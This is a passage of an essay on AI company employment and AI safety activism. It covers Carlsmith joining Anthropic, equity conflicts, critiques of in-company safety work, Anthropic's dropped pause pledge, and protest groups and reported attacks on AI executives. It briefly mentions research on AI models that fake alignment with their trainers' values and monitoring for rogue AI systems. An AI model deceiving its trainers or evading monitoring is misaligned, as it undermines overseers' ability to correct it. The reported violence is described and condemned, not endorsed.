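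Much of the dispute about complicity is a factual dispute about those two numbers. A critic who thinks the researcher removes almost nothing, or that the company's reputation for safety helps it far more than 0.1 units, would use the same method and reach the opposite answer. An engineer who maintains the safety valves at a chemical plant that ought to close is in a similar position. Most people would approve of the engineer's work if the plant is going to run anyway and the valves work, but they would think differently if inspectors let the plant stay open because the engineer works there.

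Even if the job makes the world safer, it may still be wrong to take part in a project that endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Carlsmith offered no general principle for deciding this, but he has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who do safety research at Anthropic. Colbourn evidently doesn't share this intuition, and better estimates of risk wouldn't by themselves resolve their disagreement.

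Carlsmith also considered whether he should choose as if he were setting a rule for everyone who reasons as he does. He argued that such a rule need not tell Anthropic to leave the race, even if it would wish every company to leave, because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice tells us little about theirs. This argument is weaker for employees. Hundreds of worried people have considered whether to join an AI company, many have reached the same answer, and their choices are probably correlated. An automated critique that one reader posted under the essay gave it a B− and said its main weakness was that it hardly explored how rationalisation might lead many safety researchers to the same justification. This is a good criticism, because if a hundred people each assume that one departure would change nothing, they never consider what would happen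 if they all left.

### Colleagues, pay and shares

Even someone who is right to join may later stay for bad reasons, and Carlsmith took several precautions against this. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He can publish anything else about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans. He wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as much as he wanted.

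These terms are much better than those of the secret agreements of 2024, and Carlsmith could publish a list of his disagreements with Anthropic before his first day. He is more worried about misalignment than most of its staff and leaders seem to be, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. The terms may be less clear in practice, because his job is to decide what instructions a powerful AI should have, and he also writes about this often. He and Anthropic could disagree about which essays are about his work.

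He was also concerned that his colleagues would change his mind. He had already published his main views, so readers can notice if he drops them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who think differently. But he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. That is reasonable, but if his views do move, it will be hard for anyone, including Carlsmith, to tell whether he has learned something or just fitted in.

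The longest argument in the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* was about money. A reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity. If his work ever suggested that Anthropic should stop training or releasing a model, he could lose a great deal by saying so. Adam Scholl had asked Karnofsky a similar question the year before. Another commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at around $550,000 a year, though Carlsmith may be on a different pay scale.

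An Anthropic employee answered that their shares had hardly any effect on their decisions. They had made a binding pledge to give half to charity, and they couldn't remember thinking about the share price when arguing inside the company for something expensive. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought other pressures were far stronger, including friends, a secure job with high status, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. They guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects how people think about AI at least ten times as much as owning shares does.

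Giving shares away reduces the selfish temptation but can increase the total temptation. According to the employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity. Suppose an early employee has $4 million in shares and pledges half. They keep $2 million, and charities get $8 million with the match. If the match is also in shares, and a safety decision lowers their price by 10%, the employee loses $200,000 and the charities lose $800,000. An employee who cares about the charities as much as about their own wealth therefore has $1 million at stake, compared with $400,000 without the pledge.

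The employee added that even if they owned no shares, they would have nearly the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because their colleagues hold far more equity and want to support similar causes. They thought most LessWrong readers were in a similar position. If so, the conflict of interest extends to non-profits that hope for donations from Anthropic staff, including some that are supposed to criticise the company.

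Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do a lot to remove it. But the amount was large enough that he wouldn't turn it down casually. He wanted to give some away, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose later jobs, help for his family and perhaps children. For now he would accept the equity, keep discussing it with friends and advisers, and give it up if he came to think he should. He also meant to live so that he would still be comfortable if he resigned or the shares lost their value.

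Some readers thought owning shares could help a safety employee persuade colleagues, who would know that the employee stood to lose money too. This doesn't work with the public, because they often suspect that warnings about superintelligence are a way of advertising it.

Carlsmith asked whether AI companies should replace safety staff's equity with cash of the same value. This seems better than expecting individuals to refuse equity. It removes most of the conflict of interest without paying safety staff less than capabilities staff, which he feared would drive away good researchers who also care about money. A high salary still gives people a reason to keep quiet, but a fall in the share price wouldn't cost them years of savings.

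Before any shares vest, a new employee could decide what would make them leave. Carlsmith named some conditions, such as losing the freedom to write, finding better work elsewhere or concluding that he had made a mistake, but he could apply all of these leniently. Events that other people can observe, such as the company releasing a model after its own safety team has objected, would be harder to explain away later.

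### The case against safety research inside the companies

Remmelt Ellen, the critic who had complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, thinks no technical safety researcher should work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He gave four reasons in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (February 2024). First, he doesn't think safety researchers can invent general ways of controlling AI systems as fast as other engineers make those systems more complicated and connect them to more of the world. He also argued that safety results help to build products, and that studying a dangerous ability can give colleagues the idea of creating it. Third, competition pushes companies towards commercial work, and managers can move a safety researcher onto it. Finally, a visible safety team helps a company to recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

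Ellen's evidence is uneven. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain show companies becoming more commercial. But he had heard only thirdhand that Google was making safety researchers spend time on a product launch, and said he couldn't confirm it.

His first reason, if it is right, counts against technical safety research everywhere, since a university researcher has the same problem and less computing power. The point about products also depends more on the research than on where someone does it, because companies can read what outsiders publish. The last two reasons are specific to company jobs. A university researcher can't be reassigned to work on a chatbot and doesn't appear in a company's recruiting material.

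Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has argued that most good safety research also makes models more useful, which partly answers this. If Ellen's objection about products were decisive, it would rule out most of the field. Nanda's alternative test helps a researcher choose a project, but it doesn't address the reputation the company gains from employing the researcher, whatever the project.

In June 2025, Joe Rogero reached the same conclusion as Ellen in his advice to software engineers. When they ask whether to work at a frontier AI company, he always says no. He thinks the great majority of company safety work enables or excuses the building of larger models without solving the hard parts of alignment, though he doesn't think safety staff will secretly end up doing capabilities work. He credits Anthropic and DeepMind with important research, including Anthropic's work on models that pretend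 to have the values their trainers want. But he thinks companies put far more effort into making AI powerful, and that one more researcher wouldn't change the odds much.

He was just as doubtful about changing a company from within. A newcomer would have to win influence, avoid adopting the company's views, push against its commercial interests and withstand the reaction. Many safety-minded people tried this at OpenAI and left. He argued that engineers good enough for these companies can already do useful work at groups such as METR, Redwood Research and MIRI, or in government.

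The history of OpenAI's superalignment team supports him. If its leaders couldn't get the computing power the company had promised, a new engineer would presumably have less success. But he advises people to avoid these companies altogether, and OpenAI's record is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose leaders left OpenAI partly over safety.

In the EA Forum discussion, Derek Shiller asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen said he would welcome staff who limited the systems to narrower purposes, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. But if the job was close to ceremonial, he would rather the company left it unfilled and admitted it was being reckless, though he didn't expect any company to do so.

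Shiller wasn't convinced that the jobs are ceremonial, and thought some people should take them even if they are. They would learn what goes on inside the company, and could already be in place if its internal politics changed. Capabilities researchers might also take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried. A commenter on the LessWrong version defended capabilities jobs too, arguing that people in an organisation gradually come to believe similar things, and that colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone hired to work on safety.

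Conversations at lunch can change minds in either direction, however. If 20 people at a company worry about extinction and 500 don't, and everyone moves a little towards the average opinion, the 20 will change much more than the 500. The argument is strongest for a large group of worried staff who stay in touch with each other, and weakest for one worried engineer on a product team.

Ellen also objected to treating the choice as an individual one. In his reply to a reader, he compared it to a protest, which works better if many people turn up. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, a whole community would learn that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. He would accept less talented people taking the jobs as a result. Whether this would slow the companies or just make them more careless is a factual question that nobody has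 tested. Ellen's refusal to improve the companies' reputation is also partly ethical, and he might keep to it even if it achieved little.

### Staying inside to sound the alarm

Ellen told Shiller that his own view depended on whether safety staff blew the whistle. If some of them exposed bad practice, he would have some hope that having them there did good after all. Rogero also saw the appeal of an insider who could warn the world, but he had three doubts.

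He expected companies to share their most important information only with senior researchers, and to restrict it further as the stakes rose. New recruits are unlikely to learn more than existing staff, some of whom say privately that they would speak out.

Anthropic's own documents give this doubt mixed support. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to keep a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of its plans for reducing risk and to share it with all full-time employees, while the public gets a redacted version. A junior employee can therefore see whether the company has quietly become less ambitious. But the policy also advises the industry to divide up access inside a company as models become more dangerous. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. This is sensible protection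 against thieves and rogue AI systems, but it could also help identify an employee who is gathering evidence for a journalist.

Seniority matters less for some kinds of evidence. OpenAI gave its exit agreement to everyone who left, so Daniel Kokotajlo didn't have to be an executive to see its worst terms. Engineers may also see things that safety staff don't, as the defender of capabilities jobs pointed out. Rogero is probably right about a sudden secret breakthrough, but less so about a company's everyday behavior.

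His second doubt was that a whistleblower gets only one chance. The law may stop a company from firing someone who speaks out, but the company can still move them away from sensitive work, so they may hesitate until it is too late. The doubt is right about inside access, but a whistleblower can keep speaking publicly after losing it. Kokotajlo kept writing about AI after he left OpenAI, though he couldn't report what the company did after his departure. Several employees who speak out at different times can partly make up for this loss of access, as long as they don't each wait for another to go first.

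Shiller suggested that staff who can't prevent a disaster could still take the less dramatic step of leaving a record of their objections. An employee can object in writing many times without using up the one chance Rogero has in mind, and an investigator could later use the record to show what managers knew.

Rogero's third doubt is the most serious. A warning needs clear evidence, but there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious. He thinks there is already plenty of evidence of recklessness, and that it hasn't persuaded most politicians or the public. An insider may be convinced by evidence that outsiders can't recognise as proof.

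Anthropic (2026) described the same difficulty when explaining why it had changed its policy. It wrote that it had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, but the results were far more ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave no clear answer, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials end. An employee with a few documents probably can't make a convincing case if the company can't make one with all the data.

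Ellen proposed reporting clearer problems sooner. In the comments he listed the use of copyrighted books for training, the treatment of low-paid data workers and the failure to test systems for uses the company promotes. Someone replied on LessWrong that nobody had blown the whistle because current models weren't yet an existential danger, and that people would risk their careers when one was. Ellen thought waiting until then would leave no margin for error. A copyright lawsuit might slow a company down, but it wouldn't show whether the next model is safe, and it would reach court only if judges cared about the copyright.

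Broken promises lie between these two kinds of evidence. Anyone could understand that OpenAI broke its promise to its superalignment team without agreeing about how dangerous the models were. A safety employee who hopes to raise the alarm should want their company to make specific promises, because the employee can point to any that are broken. Anthropic has made fewer specific promises since February 2026.

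### Anthropic's record before 2026

Someone who joins Anthropic for its attitude to safety has to believe it is more trustworthy than its rivals. Carlsmith believes this and said he felt more comfortable there than he would at some of the others, but he also listed the main complaints against the company.

Some early investors seem to have understood that Anthropic would not build models more capable than everyone else's, which it later did. Carlsmith thought it would be bad if Anthropic had made such a promise and broken it. But he thought the company had given up real advantages by holding back at first, which suggests that it was sincere and later changed its mind. In his view, benefiting from a sincere reluctance that didn't last is different from breaking a promise.

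That may be a fair view of Anthropic's character, but it doesn't much help someone decide whether to rely on the company. People who invested in Anthropic or joined it because it was reluctant to race ended up with a company that races, whether or not anyone lied.

Critics also said that Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. They said it hadn't defined certain early-warning tests by the time it was training models that were supposed to need them, and that its rules against model theft no longer covered employees with access to the models. Carlsmith hadn't studied these complaints in detail and thought the decisions might have been reasonable, but he took them as a sign that voluntary policies can't be relied on much. He thought the secret non-disparagement agreements were bad. He had also heard that staff were overconfident about how far Anthropic would put safety before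 profit, and planned to judge this once he was there.

In the LessWrong comments, another reader was troubled by Anthropic's lobbying. Many of its employees seemed to agree with Carlsmith that no company should be free to build superintelligence, but the reader saw no sign of this in what Anthropic told politicians. Someone else asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Several employees of AI companies had signed. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of ban and might still sign, but wanted to think more about the requirement for public support.

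### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The company promised to have stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping people make biological weapons, and to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to stop both developing and deploying models until the safeguards were adequate.

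On 24 February 2026, three months after Carlsmith was due to start, Anthropic replaced the policy. In the new one, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

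Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to study advanced models. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It has replaced its pledge to pause alone with commitments that apply when it is confident that its main competitors are doing the same.

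This is the strategy of copying the rival, which did best over a wide range of risks in Katja Grace's game. But that game had only two players. If each of several companies waits until it is confident about all the others, nobody may ever go first. Someone has to make it possible for them to check on each other. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. These evaluators could help if they are allowed to report what they find.

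Anthropic also argued that a single company might not be able to meet the old policy's later requirements. A RAND report had found that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable governments, and that doing so would probably require help from security agencies. Anthropic could have set easy requirements and claimed to meet them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

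Honesty about this is better than a fake standard, but the pledge was meant for exactly this case. A company that has promised to pause must not build a model it can't make safe to build. Under the new policy, the company can continue and publish a report about the gap.

The change also added requirements that critics had wanted. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Outside experts must review the reports once models are capable enough. Anthropic chooses the experts, though, and none of its models required a review in February. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

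### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, had pushed for the change for about a year and defended it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company couldn't change its commitments.

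Some of them got that impression from Anthropic's staff. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic wrote that he had asked employees about the company's vaguer promises not to push the frontier. In almost every conversation, they told him that the scaling policy was different because it was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. He made an exception for Karnofsky, who he said had been clear and consistent with him. Another reader disputed that exception because Karnofsky had written a report recommending "if-then commitments" of this kind.

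Both accounts can be accurate, because the policy contained a way out and employees described it to outsiders as if it didn't. Anyone can check the old policy's wording, but people who agree on it can still disagree about what a company ethically owes those who relied on its staff's sincere assurances. For someone deciding whether to work there, the practical lesson either way is that a promise the company's own board can amend is closer to a plan, and that employees may be the last to recognize this.

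Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to do so, but asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. This was reasonable, since a prediction nobody can find shouldn't get much credit.

Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to sacrifice anything to keep it. Its defenders can say that it gave fair warning instead of breaking its word in a crisis, while critics can say that it kept the pledge only as long as doing so was easy. Either way, people now know less about what Anthropic would do if safety conflicted with its survival as a business.

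Carlsmith had written that a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race by itself, and in November Michael Dickens had asked on the EA Forum what conditions would justify it. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, had given a partial answer to a similar question in an interview. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, including whether it would lead governments and rivals to act or only make them laugh.

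Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that it should expect unclear signs. The decision would then depend on its leaders' guess about politics, when they could lose the company by stopping. Michaël Trazzi asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei. He noted that, as of late 2024, a trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the company's five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first.

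### A seat at the table

Anthropic's supporters often say that a safety-minded company has to be among the leaders to have any influence. In 2023, Habryka doubted that this was enough without good reason to trust the people in charge. There is now some evidence about that influence.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and that the same ideas informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. It also expected its tests to help convince companies and governments that they had to act together, but says this mostly didn't happen. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

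So rivals copied Anthropic when this took fairly little sacrifice. That is an achievement, though nobody can say how much of it would have happened without Anthropic, since other people were proposing safety policies too. The argument for a seat at the table needs rivals to follow when the sacrifice is large, and Anthropic has now decided not to go first in that case. Its example may now discourage other companies from making commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

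This weakens some reasons for working at Anthropic more than others. A person who joined because they believed the company would stop if it couldn't make its models safe has lost the best evidence for that belief. Carlsmith had said in advance that he distrusted arguments of this kind. His own job only requires Anthropic to keep training Claude to follow the constitution and to let him improve the text. He can check both through his work, and if either stops, he will have a reason to leave that doesn't depend on guessing what Anthropic would do in a crisis.

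## Protest groups, their volunteers and company staff

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, replied "Sellout" on Twitter. She also called his explanation "grade A cope". The interviewer who recounts this in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith but began to wonder whether that was too forgiving. Other campaigners think such remarks do more harm than good. In 2026 PauseAI, the international organisation, publicly broke with the leaders of PauseAI US over how they talk about people.

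### How the groups treat employees

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name. PauseAI's *Values* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group relies heavily on volunteers, wants to be friendly to newcomers, and thinks it can speak honestly because it has no stake in an AI company. In June 2025 it held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office, over safety commitments it said the company had broken. PauseAI criticises the companies in public but mostly treats their employees as people it might persuade.

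PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its director, Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. The group campaigns for an international treaty but expects most of its effect to come from making milder safety measures more feasible. Elmore tells employees of AI companies to quit. In a farewell post to effective altruists, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company, but that they could always contact her "if you want to spill dirt or need help leaving".

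Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner started Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Both had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out". In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a Stop AI protester also jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference that month and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. The group's announcements can be much milder, such as its invitation to a peaceful two-hour protest at OpenAI's office that July (Stop AI, 2025). But of the three groups, Stop AI goes furthest in holding individuals responsible, including people in the safety communities who help the companies.

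### Rules for volunteers

PauseAI publishes two sets of rules. In the *Protesters Code of Conduct*, people who join a protest promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, make no derogatory remarks, obey the law, and report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. The *Code of Conduct* for PauseAI's events and online spaces forbids threats, name-calling and intimidation, and counts sharing someone's private information as a possible threat. Penalties range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban, and PauseAI may refer a case to the authorities.

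PauseAI doesn't mention company employees in either code, so neither has a rule on whether they may join or whether volunteers may contact them. The promise to treat everyone with respect presumably covers an engineer who walks past a protest. An engineer could also listen to PauseAI's plans without joining, because its meetings are open and anyone can enter its Discord chat server. This openness makes it easy for curious staff to find out what campaigners think, but it also means PauseAI can't keep much from the companies.

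It is less clear what counts as a derogatory remark. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a critic complained about the chants "Anthropic sucks!" and "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" Someone replied that the second was tame for a protest. That seems right, and "reckless" at least criticizes Hassabis's conduct, which he could defend or change.

The groups publicly reject violence. Elmore told Goldman that her side of the movement vets volunteers, tightly controls its messages and explicitly prohibits violence. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent, though it accepts breaking the law.

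### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took only water, electrolytes and vitamins, and was still on strike two weeks later, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He delivered a letter to Dario Amodei urging an immediate halt to frontier AI development. He also called on Anthropic's employees, managers and directors to stop what they were doing and help repair the harm.

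Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike a few days later outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and a third man began one too. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked everyone at the company to do everything in their power to stop the AI race. He asked Hassabis only to promise publicly to release no new frontier models if rival companies promised the same.

Particle's *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* reports that neither company responded immediately. In January 2026, Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to a conditional pause. The organisers of a later march, Stop The AI Race, pointed out that this had been the main request of the September protest. The strike may have helped, but he could have said the same without it, since he had talked about pausing years earlier. His statement was also weaker than a promise to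 pause.

The hunger strikers chose two companies whose leaders talk about the danger themselves. That makes sense tactically, because a hunger strike puts the most pressure on people who share the strikers' worry. Scott Alexander had warned in 2022 that campaigns of this kind hurt the companies most sensitive to shame. Trazzi's demand mostly avoided that problem because DeepMind would have to stop only if its rivals did. Employees could also act on the demand without resigning, by asking Hassabis to make that promise.

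### The "Stop the AI Race" marches

Trazzi's conditional demand became the only demand of two marches in San Francisco. The first, in March 2026, drew nearly 200 people and went from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Former employees of AI companies took part, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

The second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic. The marchers wanted every head of a major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if every other major company in the world credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan took part because he liked this demand. He says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

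The demand is clever because a company gives up nothing unless its rivals agree. A chief executive who says "I would stop if the others did" has no good reason to refuse, and one who refuses can no longer blame the race. But because the promise is conditional, outsiders would learn little from it about how much the company would sacrifice. If each company promises to pause once the others have *promised*, the pause begins when the last one signs, but if each waits until the others have *paused*, all of them can sign and nothing happens. A single company that refuses, in China for example, also releases all the others. The marchers were asking Anthropic for something close to the policy it had adopted in February.

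Effective Altruism SF, a local group, advertised the July march to its members as an "Underrated & Neglected Impact Opportunity". In the same newsletter, it asked readers to call their representatives about a global pause and invited them to an AI safety career fair on 24 July. The employers it listed as hiring included MATS and Epoch AI but no frontier AI company. So at least one effective altruist group now treats protesting outside AI companies as an ordinary activity for people seeking safety jobs. Later that month, employees of the AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development (Fortune (2026)).

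Protests had not yet drawn many people from outside these circles. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a crowd in San Francisco small enough to fit into a couple of train carriages. Few passers-by would have understood one of its signs, which demanded a pause from anyone not "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the reason OpenAI's board gave for firing Sam Altman in 2023.

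### Whether ties to the companies keep people quiet

Elmore did not always oppose safety jobs at AI companies. In the discussion under her *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she said that in 2016 she wanted safety people to join OpenAI, which was then small enough for newcomers to affect its culture. She thinks this changed with ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a way to improve it, and safety staff could no longer get them to do anything that hurt the business.

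But she thinks these jobs do more harm by keeping people quiet. Some employees have signed confidentiality agreements. Other people work with company staff, hope to be hired by a company one day, or assume that their friends there must be right. As a result, she says, effective altruists don't speak out about the danger, and the public pressure that could lead to regulation is weaker than it should be.

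In one survey of EA Forum users, quoted by a commenter under Elmore's farewell post, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% would want one after a particular event or threshold. These groups total 60%, while only 5% wanted to accelerate. Most of the alignment researchers in the 2024 survey also seemed to favour a pause or a slowdown. Yet fewer than 200 people came to the first march. Elmore's explanation is possible, but people may also stay at home because they don't expect a march to achieve anything.

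A technical researcher commenting on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* was "profoundly disappointed" by how closely effective altruists in the Bay Area work with AI companies. The researcher said policy professionals were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. But the researcher still worked with the companies when doing so improved safety.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed splitting the 80,000 Hours job board, thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. He agreed that ties to powerful institutions can keep people quiet, but had the impression that this affected people who wanted policy jobs more than people who dealt with AI companies. He argued that this shows at most that some effective altruists should keep their distance, and that others can use a company job to be heard. He thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety and security, for example, would have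 had much less influence if outsiders had written it.

Elmore called such papers toothless. She thinks alignment research can't succeed in time, whereas countries have agreed on non-proliferation treaties before. She therefore thinks the most important thing is for society to see building larger models as wrong. Cotton-Barratt replied that a pause would be harder than any past treaty because AI is so valuable to the economy. He thought something would have to change first, such as scientists coming close to a consensus or people becoming alarmed about AI's effects on everyday life.

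If a pause depends on scientific consensus, company researchers matter a great deal to the campaign, whether they speak out or stay silent. Cotton-Barratt therefore has a good reason to want them in their jobs, and Elmore has a good reason to complain if they don't say what they think. A researcher who publishes alarming results but never says whether development should continue gives campaigners evidence but not the expert opinion they also need.

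Another commenter, Jason, asked what would happen if all the effective altruists at AI companies left. Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the companies, but thought the safety movement would become clearer and stronger. Someone asked why the companies paid these people so much if they made no difference. Will Aldred suggested that these employees could be helping to build profitable products without making the companies any more careful. That position is coherent, but it implies that their leaving would affect a company, at least until it replaced them.

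Confrontation also has drawbacks for campaigners. A donor who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of Elmore's earlier writing, objected that she had written off people like them in her farewell post. Another reader explained that she was mainly criticising those who think the companies may well kill everyone but stay friendly with their staff. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore predicted that effective altruism would split into camps for and against the AI industry. Campaigners would lose something in a complete split, because the companies employ many of the people who do technical research. One campaigner wrote in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that meetings with politicians could not work without such research to point to.

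### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reported that callers had told police that Kirchner, the co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to OpenAI offices and "murder people". According to a news report copied in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, employees were told to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid wearing the company's logo.

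Stop AI said that Kirchner, a senior member, had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member, who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group condemned him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, though this may have been before Stop AI existed. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and the claims about him remained allegations.

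On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Two days later, police arrested two people aged 23 and 25 after gunfire near Altman's home. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts the gunfire as a second attack on the home, but another report in Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether the shooting was targeted. None of these reports describes a conviction.

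AI safety groups quickly distanced themselves from the attack, as Duffy reported for CNN in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI both said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, but he had used their public forums. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its Discord server over two years and said none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

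A group can ban such a person but can't do much about what he does next. The warnings Stop AI says it gave in November were more useful than a ban, and they give even hostile campaigners a practical reason to know whom to call at an AI company.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the groups, blamed their talk of imminent extinction. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that young, anxious followers can become radicalised. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

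Weiss-Blatt may be right that frightening claims affect unstable people, but campaigners are not the only people who make them. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks the risk of disaster is at least one in ten. People who believe this can't reasonably keep it secret, but they can control what they tell others to do about it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 and soon parted with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. A remark like his is a much clearer reason to intervene than a sign about extinction.

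### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

Around September 2026, PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed the leaders of PauseAI US. In a statement that readers quoted in the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI supported pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character. "We do not make humans the problem," it wrote. It considered such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence and said the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring into talks.

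Eliezer Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had good reason to cut its ties, and said he would probably rename his organisation if he were in its position. But he didn't endorse all its reasons, and many readers who disliked Elmore's behaviour rejected the main one, arguing that harmful actions are some of the best evidence of a person's character and that people need to discuss who they can trust. According to one reader, Richard Ngo thought PauseAI was becoming too conciliatory to recognise malicious people. Ngo had argued in 2023 for good relations with AI researchers.

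One participant's complaint shows why accuracy matters more here than a ban. He said Elmore had repeatedly harassed him online and compared him to a defender of slavery. They had quarreled over a tweet that she took as friendly to AI companies and he said was a joke. Another reader had taken it the same way and didn't blame her. As someone else told him, the problem was that she was wrong about his character. A rule against calling people evil based on one tweet would protect him while still letting people list Altman's broken promises.

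PauseAI may also have had a financial reason to adopt a stricter rule than it needed. A commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund refused to fund the group under a rule against advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, and that the rule was broad enough to cover jokes by fictional characters.

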